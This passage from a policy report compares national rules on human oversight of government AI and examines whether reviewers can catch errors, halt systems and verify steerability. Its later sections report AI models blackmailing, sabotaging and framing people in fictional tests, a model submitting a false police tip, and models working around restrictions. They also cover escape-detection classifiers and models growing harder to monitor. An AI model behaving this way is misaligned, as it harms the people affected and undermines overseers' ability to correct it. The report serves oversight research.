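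The most useful feature for outsiders is that departments must publish their assessments. In November 2025, the government also published an early version of a register of its AI systems, compiled from these assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critical study of the register, cites research showing that an algorithm's outputs are often not enough to hold anyone accountable if the organization's workflows are undocumented. For the work permit tools, holding anyone accountable would mean knowing how long an officer spends on a file the tools have already approved.

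### Britain's guidance and transparency records

Britain has no single directive like Canada's. A civil servant who wants to automate benefit decisions has to consult AI guidance, a transparency policy, and data protection law. The armed forces have their own policy.

The UK government's guidance is the AI Playbook, published in February 2025. Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government published* lists its ten principles, the fourth of which is meaningful human control at the right stages. Under the government's wording, as archived in July 2026, people must have "meaningful control over the AI system throughout the product's lifecycle", monitor its behavior continuously and have plans to prevent harm. DWF's *UK Government launches new AI Playbook* notes the emphasis on human intervention in high-risk decisions.

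Although the principle includes the word "must", the Playbook creates no offense or fine, and no regulator enforces it. The principle is also less specific than the Canadian directive, because each department decides which stages are the right ones. Its advantage is breadth, since it covers both monitoring and correction and applies to a chatbot that answers parking permit questions as well as to a system that decides claims.

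Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments and many of the public bodies they sponsor must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. A record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. There are exceptions for national security and some other sensitive matters.

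A record lets a journalist or claimant see whether a department says a human checks a tool's results, but it doesn't give anyone control over the tool. The requirement comes from government policy, so a department that publishes nothing faces criticism rather than a fine. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January, almost a year after the government made the standard mandatory for them.

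### Britain's law on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is the part of the British system that courts and a regulator can enforce. Section 80 came into force on 5 February 2026 and replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. It applies to both companies and public bodies.

The old Article 22 prohibited organizations from making significant decisions about people entirely by computer, except in a few situations, such as when the law authorized it. The law firm Freshfields explains that the new act largely removes this prohibition but keeps it for significant decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion.

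Elsewhere, organizations may automate such decisions if they provide safeguards. Under the new Article 22C, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, people must be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. The organization must also tell them about the decision.

A British version of the disability claims agent would fall under the stricter rule because it reads medical letters. It couldn't refuse a claim by itself unless the claimant had explicitly consented or the automation met legal conditions that include a substantial public interest. An agent that decided parking permit applications from an address and a vehicle registration could refuse them by itself, but the applicant could then ask for a person to review the decision.

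Like appeals under M-25-21, these rights mostly help people who notice a mistake and can challenge it. Canada's rule for levels III and IV protects everyone else better because a human decides before a refusal goes out. The British approach costs less where most automated decisions are right and mistakes are easy to reverse.

All of this depends on when a decision counts as automated. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarizes the test as whether a decision with legal or similarly significant effects was made without meaningful human involvement. The special rules don't apply if a caseworker studies the file and can change the result, but they should if she just clicks "approve" on every recommendation. A department therefore has a reason to describe the caseworker's involvement as meaningful, much as an American agency has a reason to argue that AI isn't the principal basis for a decision.

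The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. FSP's *UK data protection reform and maintaining adequacy* points out that ministers can also use secondary legislation to expand on what meaningful human involvement is and to add safeguards. This power lets ministers update the law as the technology changes, but a government that wanted to automate more could use it to set a low standard.

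The regulator can investigate, order an organization to change its practice and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2022 it has generally preferred public reprimands to large fines for public bodies. People can also go to court, including for compensation, an option that neither M-25-21 nor the Canadian directive itself provides.

### British defense policy

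The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) commits the ministry to using AI widely, requires it to consider human control among other issues, and makes five ethical principles for military AI mandatory. Britain says weapons that select and attack targets must have human involvement suited to the context. This standard is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

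Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), published in November 2024, turns the principles into instructions. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need approval at a more senior level. JSP 936 is broader than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 because it covers office software as well as weapons, but it lacks detailed criteria like the directive's for approving autonomous weapons.

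JSP 936 binds the ministry's civilian and military staff, as well as vendors whose contracts require them to follow it. The ministry checks its own compliance, and managers or the chain of command deal with breaches. As in the US, the public has little way of finding out whether senior officials have ever rejected a system.

### Australia's accountable officials

Australia relies on making particular people responsible. Its Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, issued by the Digital Transformation Agency, first took effect in September 2024. The second version, in effect since 15 December 2025, phases in new duties for individual uses of AI. The policy is mandatory for most central government agencies but does not cover the defense portfolio or the intelligence agencies. Government-owned bodies with a separate legal identity are only encouraged to follow it.

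Every agency must name at least one accountable official to carry out the policy, and must publish a statement on how it uses AI. For each use that meets the policy's risk criteria, the agency must also name an accountable owner, enter the use in an internal register and assess its impact. The criteria include AI that materially influences administrative decisions, so they would cover the claims agent.

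With a named owner, an Australian agency should already know whose job it is to act if a monthly report shows that refusals for one illness have doubled. NSPM-11's definition leaves this open. But the Australian policy doesn't reserve any class of decision for humans, so the owner could let the agent refuse claims by itself if the assessment supported that.

The Australian government's assessment tool includes questions about whether the agency can monitor the system and whether it has clear processes for people to intervene or safely disengage it. These questions cover most of what NSPM-11 calls controllability. An agency that rates a use as low-risk can stop after the first part of the assessment. A high-risk use needs oversight from a senior executive or governance board, and the agency must inform the Digital Transformation Agency. Australia does not require an outside expert to review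 the answers, whereas Canada does from level II upward.

The Australian Government AI Technical Standard, published in July 2025, gives engineers more detail, from designing and testing a system to monitoring and retiring it. It labels some criteria "required", but the policy doesn't appear to make the standard itself compulsory. An agency can adopt it or write parts of it into a contract.

The model purchasing clauses are also optional and, like the EU's, bind a vendor only if it agrees to them. The Digital Transformation Agency wrote them for vendors that use AI while providing a service and for vendors that supply an AI system.

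The policy sets no penalty for a breach. The accountable official reports to the head of the agency, and the national audit office can examine an agency and report to Parliament. In February 2025 the audit office found that the tax office's arrangements for governing AI were partly effective.

Australia's policy might not have covered Robodebt, the country's best-known failure of automation. From 2015 the scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, and the government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The calculation was simple arithmetic, which the policy's definition of AI probably excludes. The Canadian directive would have been a better fit, since it covers systems that replace an official's judgment, whatever technology they use.

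### What "secure and controllable" means in China

The Chinese phrase *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable", is older than the current interest in AI. The National Security Law of 2015 calls for core information technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be secure and controllable. The law is about the country's control over its technology and doesn't describe human oversight of automated decisions.

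Trial rules from 2017 gave the phrase a more exact meaning for products that the state reviews on security grounds. Officials had to consider four main risks:

- that somebody could illegally control, disrupt or shut down the product;
- that the supply chain was insecure;
- that the vendor could use its access to collect users' data illegally;
- that the vendor could exploit its customers' dependence on it.

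All four are about vendors, attackers and data, and none is about whether operators can see why a product refused a claim.

The Measures for Cybersecurity Review, whose current version took effect in February 2022, replaced this list but kept most of the concerns. They cover purchases by operators of critical information infrastructure, including important government systems, when the purchase may affect national security. Article 6 requires these buyers to get the vendor to promise not to illegally take users' data or illegally control or manipulate their equipment, and not to cut off products or essential technical support without a legitimate reason.

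The Chinese commitment is similar to NSPM-11's ban on vendor interference, but it also expressly covers the withdrawal of technical support. It allows a vendor to stop for a legitimate reason, though the measures don't define what counts as one.

Chinese regulators can order an operator to stop using a product that skipped or failed a required review, and can fine the operator between one and ten times the purchase price. In May 2023 they announced that products from the American memory chipmaker Micron had failed a review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. A foreign AI product could go through the same process.

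China's purchasing rules also favor domestic products. Since late 2023, government standards for buying computers have required processors and operating systems that passed a state evaluation as "secure and reliable", a closely related phrase. The first approved processors all came from Chinese companies. Since January 2026, products that qualify as domestic have also had a 20% price advantage when they compete with foreign ones. Foreign-owned factories in China can qualify, so the preference depends on where a product is made as well as who owns the company.

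### Human supervision in China

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published guidelines on large AI models in government work. The agencies suggest using the models for public services, inspections, office work and decision support. They also tell local governments to share computing power and models instead of each building their own.

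The guidelines give models a supporting role. Officials are supposed to guard against "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) and remain responsible for the work. Unlike the Canadian directive, the guidelines don't list decisions that only a human may make. They do bar officials from entering state secrets or other sensitive information into models that aren't approved for it. The guidelines set no penalties of their own, but breaking the secrecy rules is an offense under separate laws.

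Laws that don't mention controllability impose stronger duties of human review. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, an agency must check records from automatic equipment, such as traffic cameras, before they can serve as evidence for a penalty. The Personal Information Protection Law, which also applies to state bodies, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse the decision if it was made only by automated means.

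A benefits claimant in China could in principle use that second law against a claims agent. But if the agency refused to comply, she would mostly have to rely on a higher state body to order a correction or discipline the officials responsible. China has no independent data protection regulator she could turn to.

### New York's statute after its amendments

In December 2024, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act). The version the legislature passed was stricter than any American federal rule for civilian agencies. It would have barred state agencies from using automated systems to decide on public benefits, or other matters affecting people's rights or safety, without continuing and meaningful human review. It would also have required agencies to assess each system's impact at least every two years.

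New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it, and amendments enacted in early 2025 removed much of this one. The amended law mainly requires three things:

- agencies must publish information about the automated tools they use in employment decisions;
- the state's Office of Information Technology Services must keep an inventory of agencies' AI systems;
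- agencies may not use AI to displace state employees or weaken their rights under existing union agreements.

The statute no longer appears to contain a general duty of human review, so summaries based on the 2024 bill overstate what it requires. The job protections may help indirectly. An agency that can't replace its caseworkers with the claims agent still has people who know how to decide a claim, though it doesn't have to let them check the agent's decisions.

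That duty comes instead from a policy that the technology office issued in January 2024. The policy requires human oversight of AI and forbids systems that make final decisions automatically. This is broader than the Canadian rule, which allows fully automated decisions at levels I and II. But the office can change its policy without a legislative vote, and the policy gives claimants no right to sue.

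The state comptroller, an elected official who audits agencies, reported in April 2025 on how four of them were applying the policy. The comptroller found the state's AI governance inadequate, partly because agencies had received too little guidance on how to apply the policy.

### The five compared

The most specific rules have less legal force than some others. Canada's directive specifies when a human must decide but sets no fixed penalty. Britain's statute is backed by a regulator and fines, but the affected person usually has to ask for a human. The table covers rules for civilian government.

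| Place | Legal force | Control required | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Directive, mandatory for most departments | Human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Treasury Board Secretariat; outside experts from level II | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board |
| Britain | Statute for automated decisions; policy for transparency records; guidance for human control | Human intervention on request; tighter limits where health or other sensitive data is used | Information Commissioner's Office; courts | Orders, reprimands, fines or compensation under the statute; none fixed for the rest |
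| Australia | Policy, mandatory for most central agencies | Named owner and impact assessment for riskier uses | Accountable officials; Digital Transformation Agency; national auditor | No set penalty |
| China | Laws and regulations on security and data; guidelines for large models | Mainly secure supply and data; models only assist officials | Cyberspace regulators; higher state bodies | Orders to stop and fines under the security rules; discipline for officials |
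| New York | Statute on disclosure; state technology policy on oversight | Public information and an inventory by statute; human oversight by policy | Technology office; state comptroller | No set penalty found |

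## Can people exercise the control that the rules assume?

Three rules depend on somebody noticing when an AI system is wrong: Canada's requirement that a human make the most serious decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and the oversight duty in OMB's minimum practices. Studies suggest that people often miss these errors, or that they reverse good recommendations along with bad ones. One AI company says it can now halt a research model within 35 seconds, but another reportedly took more than two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to a police website. Steering a model is also uncertain, because training that changes its behavior in one setting may have little effect in another.

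### Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The problem is older than AI agents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Fourteen, including an earlier version of the Canadian directive, emphasize officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it.

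Green argues that all three approaches are weak. An agency can get around a restriction on fully automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that they don't. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges, in contrast, often rejected a risk tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Whether the extra detention was a mistake depends partly on how one weighs liberty against risk, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

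Green also says oversight policies create a false sense of security because they let agencies adopt faulty tools and then blame junior staff for the results. A caseworker who approves 200 recommendations a day could take the blame for a wrong refusal, even though her manager set a pace that left no time to read the files.

Some oversight works. Green cites an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that predicts which children are at risk of neglect or abuse. They may have been able to do this because they dealt with the reports themselves and had information that the score didn't reflect. A benefits caseworker who sees only a score and a summary from the same AI is less likely to find a mistake.

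A more recent study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), examined how professionals use AI recommendations in hiring and lending. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a generic AI that discriminated. The researchers compared these decisions with ones that people made without AI, and also held interviews and workshops.

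Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent that discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias about nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit that ran the project, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The study's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Still, the study suggests that an agency worried about bias will gain more from fixing the AI than from adding a reviewer.

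EU Policy Lab (2024) reported earlier that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". That is compatible with the later finding if they ignored both AIs about equally often, but it complicates the EU's approach. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the Act's reference to over-reliance on AI as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. A warning about over-reliance does little to correct a loan officer who already ignores the AI and follows his own prejudices.

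The experiment is also a hard test of oversight, because discrimination is difficult to see in a single case. An AI's recommendation of one qualified applicant over another may not look wrong. Reviewers might be much better at spotting a refusal letter that misstates the claimant's income. Oversight can also go beyond checking single files. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), says organizations can add human judgment during design, during live monitoring or after a decision.

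A reviewer can make results worse. Suppose the disability claims agent makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong. One caseworker overrides 100 of the recommendations but is no better than chance at spotting the wrong ones. She corrects 10 mistakes and reverses 90 correct recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 180. A second caseworker overrides half of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones. She corrects 50 mistakes and adds 18, so the number falls to 68.

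The first caseworker made 100 overrides and the second made 68, so an auditor who only counted overrides might think the first was more careful. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If the agent improves until only one in a hundred is wrong, she has to be more than 99 times as likely, so better AI makes it harder to find a reviewer who reduces errors. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agency may reasonably accept several unnecessary payments to prevent one wrongful refusal, and it can have caseworkers review only the refusals.

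An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into their normal work and intercepting the resulting decisions before they reach anyone. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness, but not to choose between two similar training courses. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors, so the agency also has to check how often reviewers override correct recommendations.

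Walter (2023) would require this kind of evidence, relying on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Green proposes a similar two-stage condition for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first justify the algorithm in writing and show that the planned oversight works. It would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Approval would be slow, but high-impact uses are a small share of US agencies' AI, so the number of reviews might be manageable. Green doesn't want agencies to respond to the evidence by letting algorithms decide alone.

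### How quickly can people stop a system?

Suppose a person does notice that an AI agent is making mistakes. The number of actions it takes before it halts depends on three delays:

actions before the halt = actions per minute × (detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay)

Suppose an agent performs 60 actions a minute. Monitoring takes 10 minutes to detect a fault, an official takes 5 minutes to decide what to do, and the stop takes effect 35 seconds later. The agent performs 600 actions during detection, 300 during the decision and 35 during the stop, for a total of 935. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

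| Improvement | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|
| None | 935 |
| The stop takes effect instantly | 900 |
| The official decides in 1 minute | 695 |
| Monitoring detects the fault in 1 minute | 395 |
| Detection and decision each take 1 minute | 155 |

An instant stop would prevent only 35 actions, while faster detection would prevent 540. The time taken to stop matters more once the other delays are short, since it accounts for 35 of the 155 actions in the last row.

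In the earlier example, an update weakened the claims agent's safeguard. The agent processed about 4,400 claims in the 11 days before the integrator's engineers noticed, and another 2,800 in the week it then took the integrator to tell the agency. At that rate, the agent would process less than one claim during a 35-second stopping delay. The agency would have gained far more by negotiating a one-day notice period than by paying for a faster switch.

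Holding decisions before they take effect can help more than any of these improvements. If the agent performing 60 actions a minute queues each one for 20 minutes, the agency can cancel all 935, because the oldest is less than 16 minutes old when the agent halts. Delaying a refusal letter by a day harms a claimant much less than a wrongful refusal does, but a hold would be useless for missile defense, which has to act immediately.

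The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026), which describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and keeps working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops too. That is a cautious choice for research, but a benefits office that copied it would lose its agent whenever the stop system failed.

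The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude the time taken to detect a problem and decide to act. Those steps can be the hard part even for a company with its own monitoring systems. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an alert at OpenAI failed to lead to the expected stop, which gave the company reason to revise its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate stages with their own safeguards. Control Room covers research, so it doesn't show that a government customer could halt an OpenAI model as quickly.

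The second case involves Anthropic. On 18 July 2026, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it was marked as spam and had not been forwarded to them.

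*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic itself discovered the tip only after more than two months. If so, Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of the 81 days. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several incidents with minimal real-world effect, and the spam label supports that description of the tip.

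These cases involve different delays, so they don't show that OpenAI responds faster than Anthropic. OpenAI reported how quickly a stop takes effect, while the Philadelphia dates cover detecting and reporting a single action. A 35-second stop would have made no difference to the tip, since one submitted form was enough to do whatever harm it could do. A check before submission or a daily review of the forms the model had sent would have helped.

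The police department wasn't operating the model, so it also had none of the controls that procurement rules give a buyer, such as action records, the right to notice and the power to suspend the model. An agency can write strict terms for the AI it buys and still receive false reports from AI that someone else runs. Its protection then depends on its own filters and on the company's willingness to tell it that the reports are false.

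Companies can shorten the delay by using software to block actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which detects attempts to escape a testing environment and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a human. If such a classifier had an independent 50% chance of detecting each harmful action, an average of one would get through before it ended the task. The chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a classifier that misses a kind of action once will probably miss it again. A classifier designed to detect escape attempts is also unlikely to flag a badly reasoned refusal of benefits.

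The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Whenever an agency changes models, it should therefore introduce a harmless fault and again time how long its staff take to find it.

### Can a buyer be sure that a model is steerable?

NSPM-11 requires agencies to assure that their AI is steerable, but a vendor's test results cover only the situations it tested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows how much this can matter. It describes attempts to train older Claude models not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas. Each test gave a model a goal and an opportunity to reach it unethically, by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity after different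 kinds of training, averaged across the three tests.

| Additional training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar opportunities | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values | About 3% |
| A set nearly three times as large | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of examples in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% or less |

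The second row shows that thousands of examples of the right behavior, in situations much like the test, removed only about a third of the misbehavior. So if an integrator says it trained the claims agent on 10,000 correctly decided claims, the agency still doesn't know whether the agent will decide the next claim correctly.

Low misbehavior scores on a test could also mislead. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehavior on it but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. An agency should therefore keep some of its test cases secret from the vendor. If the benefits agency gives the integrator all 200 of its old claims with conflicting medical letters, the integrator can train the agent on them, and a good score on those claims will be weak evidence of how the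 agent handles other claims.

The model that sent the Philadelphia tip was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. The tip shows that a model can do something unacceptable that a blackmail test would not reveal, though a single incident of a different kind doesn't prove that the training failed. Anthropic says most of the incidents in its October report were cases of "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For an agency, that weakens control as well as steering, because restrictions are one way staff correct a system.

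The last row of the table is more encouraging. Advising a person about a dilemma is quite different from facing one while operating software, but training on such advice also improved results on an older version of the company's automated audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action alone. A benefits agency might likewise get better results by explaining the purpose of each eligibility rule, but these experiments did not test benefit rules or explanations that a customer adds as instructions.

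The experiments also show why an agency should test the product it will use. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behavior used chats in which the model had no software tools. That had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training substantially reduced misbehavior, even though the model didn't need the tools to answer. A vendor's evidence from a chatbot therefore doesn't establish that an agent built on the same model will be steerable once it can send letters and make payments.

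Documents about a model's final stage of training are not enough either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different descriptions of their intended values, then gave them identical final training, and the models could still end up with different values. If an integrator replaces an agent's underlying model, the new agent may behave differently even if the integrator repeats its own training exactly, so the agency should repeat its tests.

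In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of the company's models, gave a less hopeful assessment. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some methods carried over well and others didn't. But the May experiments used older models and fictional tests, while the December statement is a broader judgment by people who work on the current models. A careful buyer should assume that steering won't carry over to a new kind of task until tests show that it does.

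Even good tests can't rule out occasional failures. If the agency runs 300 test claims and the agent follows its instructions in all of them, the agency can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At 400 claims a day, a 1% rate would mean about four failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test claims resemble the real ones, which stops being true when a new illness appears or the legislature changes the rules. An agency head can therefore give assurance that the agent was steerable on the claims tested, but the agency needs monitoring and correction for the rest.
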